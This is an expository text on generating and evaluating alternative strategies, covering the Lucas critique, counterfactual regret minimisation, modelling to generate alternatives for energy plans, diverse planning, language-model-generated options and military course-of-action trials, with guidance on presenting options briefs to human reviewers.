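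A good forecasting record doesn't show that a model will predict well under a new policy rule, because θ hardly changes while the rule stays the same. Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, explains this with American football, in which a team has four attempts to advance the ball ten yards. A team far from the opposing end usually kicks the ball away on its fourth attempt, and anyone who has watched a season can predict this without understanding the game. If the league allowed six attempts, that prediction would fail in the next match.

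Lucas argued that people can change their behaviour as soon as policy changes, so the old models may not work even for the few quarters that some policymakers hoped for. If a government announces a temporary income-tax surcharge, for example, people know their income will recover, so they immediately spend a larger share of what they have left. Lucas thought analysts could predict responses only to rules that the public understands, because people learn about unannounced changes gradually and in no regular pattern. A government that wants to forecast how citizens will respond therefore has to tell them what it is doing.

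Some researchers try to estimate the effects of a new rule without modelling every decision. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, proved that in a broad family of linear models, analysts can construct the outcome under a different rule in a way that is robust to the Lucas critique. They need only know how the economy responds to surprise departures from the existing rule that take effect at once and to news of future departures. Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, accept the theory but argue that analysts cannot recover these responses from the data when there is news about future policy.

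### When people foresee the advice

An analyst's advice can also affect what people do. Analysts often estimate a hidden quantity from people's behaviour and recommend a policy based on the estimate. They usually assume that those people expected existing policy to continue. *Equilibrium Counterfactuals* (Chemla and Hennessy, 2021) shows what goes wrong when people know that the study may lead to a new policy and act on what they expect it to be.

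In one of their examples, u is a quantity that firms know and the government doesn't. The firms' measured behaviour is m = u + γ, where γ is the policy they expect. The existing policy is 0, and the best policy would be 2u. The analyst assumes the firms expect 0, and so uses m as the estimate of u. The firms foresee that the government will set the policy to twice this estimate, so m = u + 2m, which gives m = −u. If u is 5, the analyst reports −5 and the government sets the policy to −10, when it should have been 10.

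The error is smaller when policy responds less strongly to the estimate. If the government used half the estimate instead of twice the estimate, m would equal u + m/2, and the analyst would report double the true value. If the government still used half the estimate but expecting the policy lowered m instead of raising it, the analyst would report two-thirds of the true value.

Chemla and Hennessy also apply the argument to the American corporate tax cut of 2017. Firms can deduct interest from their taxable profits, so a lower tax rate makes borrowing less attractive. Firms that expected the cut would have borrowed less in advance. An analyst who overlooked this would attribute their reluctance to borrow to a very high cost of bankruptcy, and in the calibrated example would overstate that cost eightfold. The example assumes that firms have enough foresight to predict even the analyst's mistake,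 so it shows how the bias arises but not how large it usually is.

The remedy is to look for a policy that is consistent with the estimate behind it. The analyst starts with a provisional policy, estimates u on the assumption that people expect that policy, works out the best policy for that estimate, and repeats the process until the policy stops changing. Suppose u is 5, the best policy is u/2, and firms expect the government to choose the best policy, so their behaviour is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. Each estimate of u is 7.5 minus the assumed policy. Starting from a policy of 0, the successive estimates are 7.5, 3.75, 5.63 and 4.69, which converge on 5.

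If the best policy were 2u, the same steps would swing further from the truth each time, although the analyst could still solve the equation directly. The method also requires people to understand how the analyst will use the data. An earlier paper, Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* (1984), proposed modelling the policymaker's choices too, with advice as part of the process.

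### Moves that nobody has made

When everyone in the job market goes to university, the firm never meets an applicant without a degree, so hiring records can't show its rule for such applicants. The rule still matters because everyone attends to avoid being rejected under it. Hammond and colleagues note that the firm could hire non-graduates with any probability up to 3/5 and everyone would still attend, since a lazy worker gets 3 by attending and at most 5 × 3/5 = 3 by not attending.

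To predict what the firm would do, the analyst needs to know what the firm would infer from a missing degree. If a non-graduate is hard-working with probability p, hiring that person brings the firm 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 on average, while rejection brings −p. Rejection is better only if p is below 1/3. Half of all workers are hard-working, so rejection makes sense only if the firm believes that non-graduates are lazier than average.

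That belief is reasonable if the applicant chose not to attend, because university takes more effort for lazy people. It is unreasonable if a fire closed the campus, because then p is 1/2 and the firm should hire. The firm sees the same application in both cases, so a branch needs to specify why the applicant has no degree and whether the firm knows the reason.

Game theorists sometimes deal with unreached points by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes, so that every point is sometimes reached. If hard-working and lazy people fail to enrol by mistake equally often, half of the non-graduates are hard-working. The firm would then hire non-graduates, and nobody would have a reason to attend. If lazy people make the mistake more than twice as often as hard-working people, p falls below 1/3 and the equilibrium survives. Whether the equilibrium is stable therefore depends on the assumed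 relative rates of very rare mistakes.

A flood agency has the same difficulty if it has never ordered a compulsory evacuation. Residents would probably infer from such an order that the agency expected an exceptional flood, and more of them might leave than after an ordinary warning. If the agency issued these orders routinely, residents would stop drawing that inference. The agency can't tell from records of ordinary warnings how residents would respond in either case.

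### Counterfactual regret in game-solving programs

Programs that play poker also need to evaluate moves they seldom make. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced a method now called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself for many rounds, and at every decision point it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than its strategy at the time. The calculation starts from the counterfactual value of an action a for player i:

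v(I, a) = Σ_h π₋ᵢ(h) × u(h, a)

I is everything the player knows, such as their own cards and the bets so far, and each h is a situation that fits this knowledge. π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the other players' moves lead to h, and u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff from taking action a at h if everyone then follows their current strategy. The formula leaves out the probability that the player's own moves lead to h, so the program can evaluate actions in positions it currently avoids.

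The regret for an action is its counterfactual value minus the average value under the player's present strategy. If R(I, a) is the sum of these regrets over all rounds so far, the program's next strategy is

σ(I, a) = max(0, R(I, a)) / Σ_b max(0, R(I, b))

where b runs over all the available actions. The program therefore chooses actions in proportion to their total regret and drops those with a negative total. If no total is positive, it chooses all actions equally often. In two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of its strategies over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium.

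Suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak card, and bets with every strong card and half of the weak ones. The player can fold and lose 1, or call, which loses 2 against a strong card and wins 2 against a weak one. The player faces a bet from a strong card with probability 0.5 and from a weak card with probability 0.25. The counterfactual value of calling is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, and that of folding is 0.75 × (−1) = −0.75. If the player has been calling half the time, the average is −0.625, so the regret is 0.125 for calling and −0.125 for folding. After a first round like this, the program would always call. The simulated opponent would then learn to bluff less, and calling would become less attractive.

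These values are averages over all hands, so a reviewer should not read them as the result of a particular hand. Suppose a player folded to a bet, and the reviewer asks what calling would have earned. The value of −0.5 is not the answer, because it includes hands in which the opponent would not have bet. Given the bet, the opponent holds a strong card with probability 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3, so calling would have lost 2/3 on average, still less than the 1 lost by folding.

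Even this corrected figure describes the program's simulated opponent. If the actual opponent never bluffs, calling would have lost 2 for certain. The reviewer needs evidence about that opponent, such as past hands or the hidden card. An equilibrium strategy limits how much any opponent can win on average, but it is not a prediction of what the actual opponent would have done. Each round's regret is also calculated with the opponent's strategy held fixed, because the opponent adapts only in later rounds.

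Newer versions of the method use neural networks to handle larger games. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that counterfactual values are hard for a network to learn because the probabilities in the formula become tiny in long games and vary widely between decision points. Its program instead learns the regret divided by the probability of reaching the decision point, which is 0.125 / 0.75 = 1/6 for calling in the example. The program converged faster than comparable programs in standard test games. The divided regret is also more useful to a reviewer because it measures the gain in hands that reach the decision, but it still depends on the simulated opponent.

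### Reporting a branch both ways

Before comparing strategies, an analyst should list everyone whose behaviour affects the outcome, how each of them could learn of the change, and how soon they could act on it. If the flood agency considers warning every time, part of the list might look like this:

| Who | What they would notice | When they could adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | More sirens, most of them without a flood | Over a season |
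| The hospital | Fewer rescues after each siren | After several false alarms, or at once if the agency tells it |
| Drivers passing through | Only tonight's siren | Not before the flood |

The hospital belongs on the list because it calls in staff when the siren sounds. In the old records, a rescue followed 21% of warnings. If the agency warned every time, this share would fall to 8% even if residents responded as before. The siren would then no longer help the hospital tell dangerous nights from safe ones, so the hospital would need the river readings instead.

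The analyst then computes each branch twice, first with everyone's strategy frozen and then with the people on the list adapting as far as they can. If the adapted game has several equilibria, the report should give the result for each. Where nobody has seen how people would respond, the analyst has to state an assumption or have someone play the other side, as in a wargame. For the flood agency, the share of nights with a rescue would be:

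| Strategy | Residents respond as before | Warnings lose half their effect if issued every time |
|---|---|---|
| Warn every time | 8% | 12% |
| Warn only when the river rises fast | 10% | 10% |
| Always wait | 16% | 16% |

The agency may not know how much effect the warnings would lose, but the analyst can calculate how large a loss would change the ranking. Warning every time prevents rescues on 8% of nights if residents respond as before, and it matches the selective strategy if it prevents them on 6%. The agency should warn every time only if it expects the warnings to keep at least three-quarters of their effect.

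## Generating a set of alternative strategies

The flood agency compared warning every time, warning only when the river rises fast, and always waiting. Closing the underpass might have worked better than all three, but a comparison can rank only the strategies included in it. Computers can now propose thousands of options for a single decision. Many will be unworkable or nearly identical, so the analyst needs a way to find a few workable ones that differ in ways people care about.

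### Why one optimum is not enough

Suppose a region needs 100 units of electricity. Wind costs 10 a unit, solar 10.5 and gas 11, and the region can get at most 80 units from wind, 80 from solar and 60 from gas. The cheapest plan costs 1,010. Alternative plans can cost at most 5% more, which sets a limit of 1,060.5.

| Plan | Wind | Solar | Gas | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1,010 |
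| No solar | 80 | 0 | 20 | 1,020 |
| Most solar | 20 | 80 | 0 | 1,040 |
| No wind | 0 | 80 | 20 | 1,060 |
| Most gas | 40 | 0 | 60 | 1,060 |

A planner who ran the model once would see only the first row, and would not learn that the region can do without wind turbines for an extra 50 if residents oppose them. The order of the rows could also change. If gas cost 10 a unit instead of 11, the plan with the most gas would cost 1,000, less than the plan in the first row.

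*Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Brill, Chang and Hopkins, 1982) argues that public planning often involves issues that a model cannot capture because they are qualitative, still unknown, or not revealed by the decision-makers. Plans that score almost the same in the model can differ greatly on these issues. In a toy problem from *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025), the only optimal plan scores 100 on the modelled goal and 1 on a second goal that the model leaves out. Giving up 1% of the first goal raises the second to 100.

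Adding more goals to the model solves only part of the problem. Analysts who use several goals usually discard a plan as inferior if another plan does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Brill warned in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979) that the best plan may be among those discarded if the model omits something important. Suppose the goals in the energy example are low cost and little gas. The cheapest plan uses no gas, so the other four count as inferior, including the one without wind turbines.

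### Searching the near-optimal set

The usual remedy is modelling to generate alternatives. The analyst first finds the lowest possible cost, v*, and then chooses a margin ε, such as 5%. The near-optimal set contains every plan x that satisfies the constraints and the condition

cost(x) ≤ (1 + ε) × v*.

Within this set, the analyst runs the model again with a new objective:

minimise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

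Here x₁ to xₙ are the quantities in the plan, and the weights w₁ to wₙ set the direction of the search. In the example, a weight of 1 on wind and 0 on the other sources gives the plan with the least wind, and a weight of −1 on wind gives the plan with the most. Most search methods differ only in their choice of weights.

The original method is called Hop, Skip, Jump. Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, describe it as follows:

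1. Find the cheapest plan.
2. Allow some extra cost, and minimise the sum of all the quantities that were above zero in that plan.
3. Repeat, each time minimising the sum of all the quantities that were above zero in any earlier plan. Stop when no new plans appear or when there are enough different ones.

The cheapest energy plan uses wind and solar, so the second search minimises their sum and finds the plan with the most gas. The third search would minimise wind plus solar plus gas, but that sum is always 100, so the method stops without finding a plan that avoids wind. A later version weights each source by the number of earlier plans that used it. Wind appeared in both earlier plans, and solar and gas in one each, so this version minimises wind next and finds the plan that avoids it.

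The margin can matter as much as the method. With a margin of 1%, every plan in the example uses at least 59.8 units of wind and at most 20.1 of gas. With a margin of 7%, the budget excludes no feasible plan. The analyst should ask how much more the decision-maker would pay for a plan that is better in other ways, and show how the margin affects the options.

Results from such searches often appear as ranges. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives* that readers can misinterpret these ranges. In the example, wind can be as low as 0 and gas as high as 60, but a plan with both would cost 1,080, which is over the limit. Lau and colleagues also caution against reading anything into how often a technology appears among the plans. That frequency depends on the search and doesn't indicate what is likely to happen.

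They propose letting people blend the plans. If all costs and constraints are linear, any blend of near-optimal plans is also near-optimal. For instance, the plan halfway between the one with no wind and the one with the most gas has 20 units of wind, 40 of solar and 40 of gas, and costs 1,060. The calculation takes seconds, even for a large energy system, so people can do it during a meeting. An environmental group could look for the plan that uses the least farmland, and a climate group could then add a cap on new gas plants to see how much farmland would be needed under the cap.

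### Finding out what a search has missed

Most searches stop after a fixed number of rounds, and nobody knows what they have missed. *ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) addresses this by drawing an inner boundary around all blends of the plans found so far and an outer boundary around everything the search has not yet ruled out. The true near-optimal set lies between them, so the widest gap between the boundaries limits how different an undiscovered plan can be from the nearest blend of known ones.

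In the energy example, the analyst could start with the five plans in the table and the range for each source: 0 to 80 for wind and solar, and 0 to 60 for gas. The method then works like this:

1. Find the point within the outer boundary that is farthest from the inner one. Here it is 0 wind, 40 solar and 60 gas. Every blend of the five known plans differs from it by at least 20 units in some source.
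2. Run the model to find the nearest plan that is within budget. This has 19.5 wind, 40 solar and 40.5 gas, and costs exactly 1,060.5.
3. Extend the inner boundary to include this plan, and move the outer boundary in to exclude the point from step 1.
4. Repeat until the widest gap is small enough. In the example, one round cuts it from 20 units to about 0.5.

Turan and colleagues compared their method with older ones on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050. They explored the capacity of six kinds of power plant and allowed each method up to 200 rounds.

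| Method | How it chooses the next search | Widest remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hop, Skip, Jump | Away from what earlier plans used | Hardly changed |
| Random | Random weights | About 4.5 GW after 200 rounds |
| Minimum and maximum | Least and most of each technology, then random | About 4.5 GW after 200 rounds |
| ORACLE | Towards the widest gap | 1 GW after 30 rounds, 0.1 GW after 144 |

Some of the older methods did better than they appear to in the table. Blends of the plans from the random and min/max searches covered nearly the same volume as blends of ORACLE's plans, but these searches had not ruled out enough to show that little was missing. Turan and colleagues also found a moderate mix of solar, wind and gas whose nearest match from the min/max search had a lot of wind and no solar. They compared the mix only with individual plans, though, and an analyst who also considered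 blends would probably have found a closer match. Hop, Skip, Jump did much worse. A reader could wrongly conclude from its plans that building a lot of wind power leaves no room for solar or gas, although all three can be built together within the budget.

ORACLE's main weakness is the time it takes to find the farthest point. In *G-ORACLE*, Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026) proved that this point can always be found at a corner of the outer boundary, so a program only has to check the corners. In the energy example, the outer boundary has six corners. Five are the plans in the table, and the sixth is the point in step 1.

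The new method was tested on a model of Europe's electricity system with 34 countries and eight quantities to explore. By round 94, ORACLE needed more than eight hours to find the farthest point, while the new method never took more than seven seconds in 247 rounds. Each round also requires two runs of the electricity model, which typically take six or seven minutes together, so the whole search takes more than a day. At the end, the remaining gap was up to 4% of each quantity's range, or 44 GW for solar panels on fixed mounts.

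These guarantees hold only for models in which blends of feasible plans are also feasible. They don't cover a choice between building a dam and not building it, because half a dam isn't a feasible plan. Viens and colleagues list tools for such problems. Some commercial solvers can return a pool of good plans. Other programs add a constraint to exclude each plan already found, then solve the problem again. An exhaustive search that finds only one plan within the cost margin proves that there are no alternatives within it.

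### Searching along people's goals

Plans can differ in ways that matter only to engineers. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) therefore began by interviewing 16 people, including managers, students and staff, about what they wanted from a German university's future energy supply. They turned the answers into 11 measures, such as investment cost, campus land use and the number of truck deliveries.

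For most measures, the researchers grouped the technologies that raise the measure most (drivers) and those that raise it least (avoiders). Pellet boilers, for example, are a driver of truck deliveries. The model then maximised and minimised the use of each group, with cost margins from 1% to 30%. This search and a conventional one that varied one technology at a time produced 691 plans. The researchers scored each plan by the preferences of 11 participants, and no plan scored best for all of them.

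Searching along goals gave a clearly wider range of results on four of the measures: investment cost, staff, technical difficulty and campus land. However, the comparison doesn't show that using goals caused the difference. On all four measures, the goal-based search varied how much equipment the university would install, whereas the conventional search varied only how much energy each technology would produce. The goal-based search also had 560 runs, while the conventional search had 130. A fairer test would give both searches the same quantities to vary and the same number of runs.

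Some goals do not fit the method. The diversity of energy sources, for example, depends on the whole mix rather than on any single technology, so the researchers could only score it afterwards. Starting from interviews still makes the analyst less likely to overlook something people care about, such as trucks driving across the campus.

### Plans made of steps

An analyst can't describe an evacuation plan by a few quantities, because it is a sequence of actions. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) defines a planning problem by its possible states, the available actions and their costs, a rule that gives the state after each action, a starting state and a goal. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

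Diverse planning means looking for several plans at once. *Polyscene* (2026) uses a definition in which the planner seeks a set Ψ of at most k plans, each with a cost of at most c, that either maximises a diversity score λ(Ψ) or reaches a required score d. Which plans count as different depends on how the score is defined. Suppose one plan opens the shelter and then sends the buses, and another sends the buses first. They differ if the score is based on a step-by-step comparison, but not if it is based only on which actions they contain.

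Many planners first generate a large number of plans and then select a varied subset. The first stage can limit how varied that subset is. According to *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), an early method that took all its plans from one search tree produced plans with essentially the same meaning.

A poorly chosen score can also give bad results in the second stage. One common score is the sum of the distances between all pairs of plans. Three plans at positions 0, 5 and 10 on a scale have a total distance of 5 + 5 + 10 = 20. Plans at 0, 9.9 and 10 have the same total, although two of them are almost identical. The smallest distance between any two plans distinguishes these sets, because it is 5 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

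The same rule helps decide how many energy plans to keep. The distance between two plans is the number of units that would have to come from a different source. The cheapest plan, the one with no wind and the one with the most gas are all at least 60 units apart. Each of the other two plans in the table is only 20 units from one of these three, so it adds much less variety.

Sometimes people want to change their current plan as little as possible. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) describes earlier work on two ways to do this. One finds the smallest change to a plan that would achieve a different goal, and the other finds the smallest change to a strategy that would make a desired state likely. Both resemble the search for a few better decisions in a past run, except that they have no past events to hold fixed.

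If a planning problem has no solution, changing the plan will not help. In an example from Gigante and colleagues, a truck at a depot has to deliver meat to a butcher and coffee to a café. The driver is at the café and cannot walk to the depot, so no plan works. Their method searches for the smallest change to the problem itself, and one such change is to have the driver start at the depot. They call the altered problem a counterfactual scenario, although it describes a possible future arrangement rather than a past case.

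The method can answer two kinds of request:

- At least one plan should have a certain property. For example, the truck should be able to visit the café before the butcher. There is no road in that direction, so the method suggests allowing the truck to drive there anyway. In practice, someone would have to build a road.
- Every plan should have the property. For example, the truck should always end up back at the depot. Adding this to the goal is enough.

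Gigante and colleagues studied changes to the starting state, to the goal and to the conditions under which an action is allowed. They proved that, in five of the six combinations of request and change, finding the smallest change is in the same complexity class as ordinary planning. The exception is changing the conditions for actions so that every plan complies, which may be much harder. The method measures a change by counting edits to the problem description, so the smallest change is not necessarily the easiest to make. For example, moving a driver may take one phone call, while building a road takes years. The analyst can exclude impossible changes, such as putting a truck in two places at once, but somebody still has to estimate how hard the others would be to make.

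### Options written by language models

All the methods so far rearrange actions or quantities already in a model. A language model can suggest kinds of action that nobody has listed, from only a description of the situation. But if an analyst repeats the same request, many of the answers may be variations on one idea. The analyst can get more variety by asking for options that serve a particular person's goal, forbidding the approach that earlier options took, or removing a resource they all relied on.

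Near-duplicates can be hard to spot from the wording. "Alert residents early" and "sound the siren at six" may be the same strategy, while "warn at six" and "warn at six unless the river has fallen" are different ones. A safer method is to reduce each option to a short record of who does what, when and under what condition, then merge options whose records match. A second language model can draft these records, but a person should check a sample. A simulator or an expert then has to check each remaining option, because a fluent description can include resources that don't exist, such as a bus.

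Suppose a language model writes 40 options for the flood agency. After sorting, 30 of them change the time of the warning, five move people upstairs, three open a sluice, one closes the underpass and one sends boats. To measure the variety, let pᵢ be the share of options of kind i and calculate

effective number of kinds = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).

The shares are 0.75, 0.125, 0.075, 0.025 and 0.025, which gives about 1.7. The list has five kinds of option but is only about as varied as one with two equally common kinds.

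The same list gives a rough estimate, known as the Good–Turing estimate, of the chance that the next option will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of options, which here is 2 / 40 = 5%. The estimate applies only to further answers to the same request. A differently worded request, another model or a conversation with the lock-keeper could still produce something new.

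Counting options without sorting them is uninformative. This problem is older than language models. In 1981, Chang and colleagues reported that one search algorithm tended to produce too many plans, most of which did not differ significantly.

### Military trials and wargames

Military staffs call an alternative strategy a course of action, and several armed forces are testing software that generates them. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that generates placements of up to 16 platoons among 14 locations. If all 16 platoons are different, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible placements. The program starts with 256 widely varied placements, simulates the fighting, and creates new placements by changing or combining the better ones. With ten platoons,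 it needs to test only about 4,500 placements. It then groups similar placements so that an officer can look at a few clusters.

The simulated enemy keeps to fixed routes however the battle goes, and the simulation ignores terrain and weather. A placement that wins under these conditions might lose to an opponent who adapts.

In 2025, the US Air Force tested commercial systems in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in one experiment, two systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, but the figure doesn't show how many were different strategies.

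The third experiment measured the quality of the options as well as their number. Seven teams, six from industry, brought tools for planning tasks such as moving aircraft to another base, and worked with American, British and Canadian operators. According to DVIDS, the US military's news service, the systems generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of the best system's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid.

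The gap is large, but several conditions limit what it means:

- The 97% is the result of the best system, while the 48% describes people in general. A fair comparison would use the average system or the best human team, since the best of several results tends to look better than it is.
- The figures are initial results from the organisers, who did not publish the number of options or the way they judged them along with the percentages.
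- The experiment took place in a simulation. It could not fully model the weather, so staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand.
- An option can be viable without being good, and a list of viable options can still lack variety.

One of the operators, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point. The organisers watched for invented facts, a known fault of language models, and reported none. The trial is good evidence that software can quickly produce workable first drafts for problems of this kind, but it doesn't show whether commanders who used the drafts made better decisions.

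In late 2025, the Air Force asked companies for wargaming systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a game and can play against one another or against people. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, confirmed on 30 November 2026 that the service plans to use the same tools to explore options for American and enemy forces (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He also suggested giving agents the personas of particular commanders, which might help to represent the confusion of battle.

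These are plans, not results. A game in which both sides adapt would avoid the weakness of the Swedish simulation, but if both sides use the same tools, neither will make or prepare for a move that the tools never generate. Niewood acknowledged that adversaries may think differently. Human players, or agents built on a different model, could help find the moves that the tools miss.

### When to stop and what to record

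The analyst can stop searching when more alternatives are unlikely to change the choice. For a linear model, the analyst first asks what size of difference would matter to the decision-maker. If a difference of less than five units of gas would not change the decision, the search can end when the widest gap between the boundaries is below five units.

Options from a language model or a simulator come with no such guarantee. A reasonable rule is to stop once the analyst has searched in both directions along every stakeholder's goal and a fixed number of further requests has produced no new kind of workable option. Assuming the requests are independent, 20 failures in a row would be unlikely if one request in seven produced something new, but not if one in twenty did. Ruling out a rate of one in twenty takes about 60 failures. An agency with an hour to issue a flood warning won't have time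 for this, so it should note which searches it skipped.

The analyst should also keep a list of rejected options, with the reason for each rejection and the change that would reverse it. In the energy example, the list might include these:

| Rejected plan | Reason | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| 40 solar, 60 gas | Costs 1,080, and the limit is 1,060.5 | Gas falls from 11 to 10.67 a unit |
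| 39 wind, 1 solar, 60 gas | Almost the same as the plan with the most gas | Somebody has a reason to want a little solar |
| 100 wind | The region has room for only 80 | More sites for turbines |

Each entry needs a date, the version of the model and the name of whoever rejected the plan, because prices and limits change. The reason should also make clear whether the plan broke a physical limit or a rule that someone could change. The last plan in the table would cost 1,000, less than the "optimum", so planners may want to ask why the region has room for only 80 units of wind.

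## Presenting alternative strategies for human review

In one of the US Air Force trials, software produced about 300 solutions to each problem. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need five hours, but a flood agency may have only one hour. Someone has to shorten the list, and that person makes part of the decision.

### Shortening the list

Suppose the 300 options fall into 12 groups, such as changing the time of the warning or moving people upstairs. For each group, the analyst can show a typical option and the one that differs from it most. The reviewer then has 24 options to read, which takes 24 minutes. The unusual options are worth the extra time because the reviewer might otherwise miss a real alternative, such as a warning that the agency would call off if the river fell. The analyst should split a group if its options differ in who bears the losses or in what can be undone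 later.

The analyst can safely drop duplicates and options that break a physical limit. It is riskier to drop an option because another does at least as well on every listed goal, since the list may be incomplete. Bergup and colleagues used a narrower rule in their study of a university's energy supply. Their search skipped a plan only if the model could make it cheaper without making it less distinctive in the direction of the search.

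A reviewer can also check the sorting by reading a random sample of the omitted options, but this reliably catches only frequent mistakes. If 24 of the 276 omitted options were good, a sample of 30 would miss all of them about 6% of the time, and if only one was good, it would miss that one 89% of the time.

### Finding where people disagree

When several people make a decision together, they can save time by identifying the parts of the plans they already agree on. Bergup and colleagues ranked 691 plans separately for each of the 11 participants and compared the top tenth of each ranking. No plan appeared in everyone's top tenth. The cheapest plan ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on the participant, and was in the top tenth for only three people.

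Yet every plan in every top tenth used a deep geothermal plant and the waste heat from the university's data centre at full capacity. People at a meeting could provisionally accept these two and spend their time on the heat pumps and biomass boilers, on which the participants disagreed. The disagreements did not follow people's roles, so a summary of what "students" or "management" wanted would have hidden them.

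Most participants also objected to adding up weighted scores, because an excellent result on one goal can then make up for a terrible result on another. The researchers instead scored each plan with the formula

V = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + … + wₙvₙ^γ)^(1/γ)

where each v is the plan's score on one goal, from 0 to 1, and each w is that goal's weight. With γ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum, and smaller values penalise uneven plans. For example, take two goals with equal weight. A plan that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5 overall, whatever γ is. A plan that scores 0.9 and 0.1 also gets 0.5 when γ is 1, but only 0.34 when γ is 0.2, the value that the researchers chose. An analyst who ranks options by a plain sum has settled this question on the reviewers' behalf, often without telling them.

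The ranking also had gaps. Several participants considered technical reliability important, but the energy model did not cover it. Others suggested a heat store, or waste heat from a nearby wastewater plant, but the researchers had no cost data for either. Anyone who saw only the ranked plans would not have known about these gaps.

### The options brief

An options brief sets the remaining alternatives side by side. Suppose a town can afford one flood scheme: a high embankment, a low embankment with bigger drains, or a set of mobile pumps. The brief should contain:

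- The status quo, followed forward like any other branch. If the town builds nothing, its old embankment will go on weakening, so doing nothing doesn't keep the risk where it is.
- Each option's first steps, with dates and the people responsible. If both embankments start with the same soil survey, the town can order the survey now and choose between them later.
- The assumptions that would change the choice if they were false, such as that the ground can bear the weight of a high embankment. The brief should also say whether the estimates allow for people changing their behaviour.
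- Intervals for the predicted results, with a note of what they cover. An interval that reflects only the number of past floods leaves out any doubt about the mechanism. Vague labels don't help either. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, interviewed emergency physicians about AI displays, and one said that "medium risk" would leave him or her asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?"
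- Who bears the losses. A total can look acceptable even if all the homes that a scheme fails to protect are on the same street.
- What the town could undo, by when and at what cost. It can sell pumps, but it can't get back the money it spent on concrete.
- The signs that should trigger a switch to another option. Each needs a measurement, a level and somebody who checks it, for example "if the drains overflow twice before March, the engineer calls a meeting".
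- What the analyst left out, including goals that the model ignores and options that lacked data.

Most of this list fits the criteria for decision support in Miller (2023), *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. Good support helps people identify options and their possible outcomes, judge which outcomes are likely, see how each option affects the people concerned, make trade-offs, and understand the tool itself. Miller compared five kinds of AI support and found that none helped establish how much people would care about an outcome, so somebody has to ask them.

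### Three options and two futures

The table shows how many homes each scheme would keep dry, out of 100 that would flood if the town built nothing. The next severe flood could come from the river or from heavy rain on the town itself. The figures are invented.

| Option | River flood | Rain flood | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high embankment | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| B: low embankment and bigger drains | 70 | 60 | 30 |
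| C: mobile pumps | 50 | 55 | 50 |

B dominates C because it protects more homes in both kinds of flood. The brief should still list C if the town might value being able to sell the pumps. The reviewer can then consider whether being able to sell them justifies leaving 20 more homes unprotected in a river flood, or five more in a rain flood.

An option's regret is how far its result falls short of the best result for the flood that comes. In a river flood the best result is 100, so the regret is 0 for A, 30 for B and 50 for C. In a rain flood the best result is 60, so the regret is 40 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C. A reviewer who wants the largest regret to be as small as possible would choose B. This rule requires no probabilities, but the reviewer would choose B even if a river flood were 95% likely. Adding an option to the list can also change the choice.

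If p is the probability that the next severe flood comes from the river, A protects 100p + 20(1 − p) homes on average, and B protects 70p + 60(1 − p). A is better when

30p > 40(1 − p), or p > 4/7, which is about 57%.

To rank the strategies, the analyst would have to pick a value for p. At 60%, A comes first with an average of 68 homes to B's 66. At 55%, B comes first with 65.5 to A's 64. A reviewer who saw only the ranking would not know that changing p by five percentage points could reverse it, or that nobody knows p precisely. The threshold lets the reviewer check the choice against other evidence. If hydrologists' estimates of the chance of a river flood run from 70% to 90%, they all favor A. If the estimates run from 50% to 65%, the averages are close, and it makes sense to decide on other grounds, such as cost or who would be flooded.

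The threshold applies if every home counts equally and the town's choice doesn't affect which flood comes. A rain flood would reach 80 homes with A and 40 with B. If the town considers 80 flooded homes more than twice as bad as 40, perhaps because it has emergency housing for only 50 families, it should require a higher probability before choosing A.

### Recommending an option or showing the evidence

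Miller argues that for important decisions, the brief usually shouldn't name the option that the software ranks highest. People who receive a recommendation tend to accept it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, and explanations have often failed to fix this because people don't study them. An explanation of why option A is better than option B also doesn't help someone who wants to compare options B and C.

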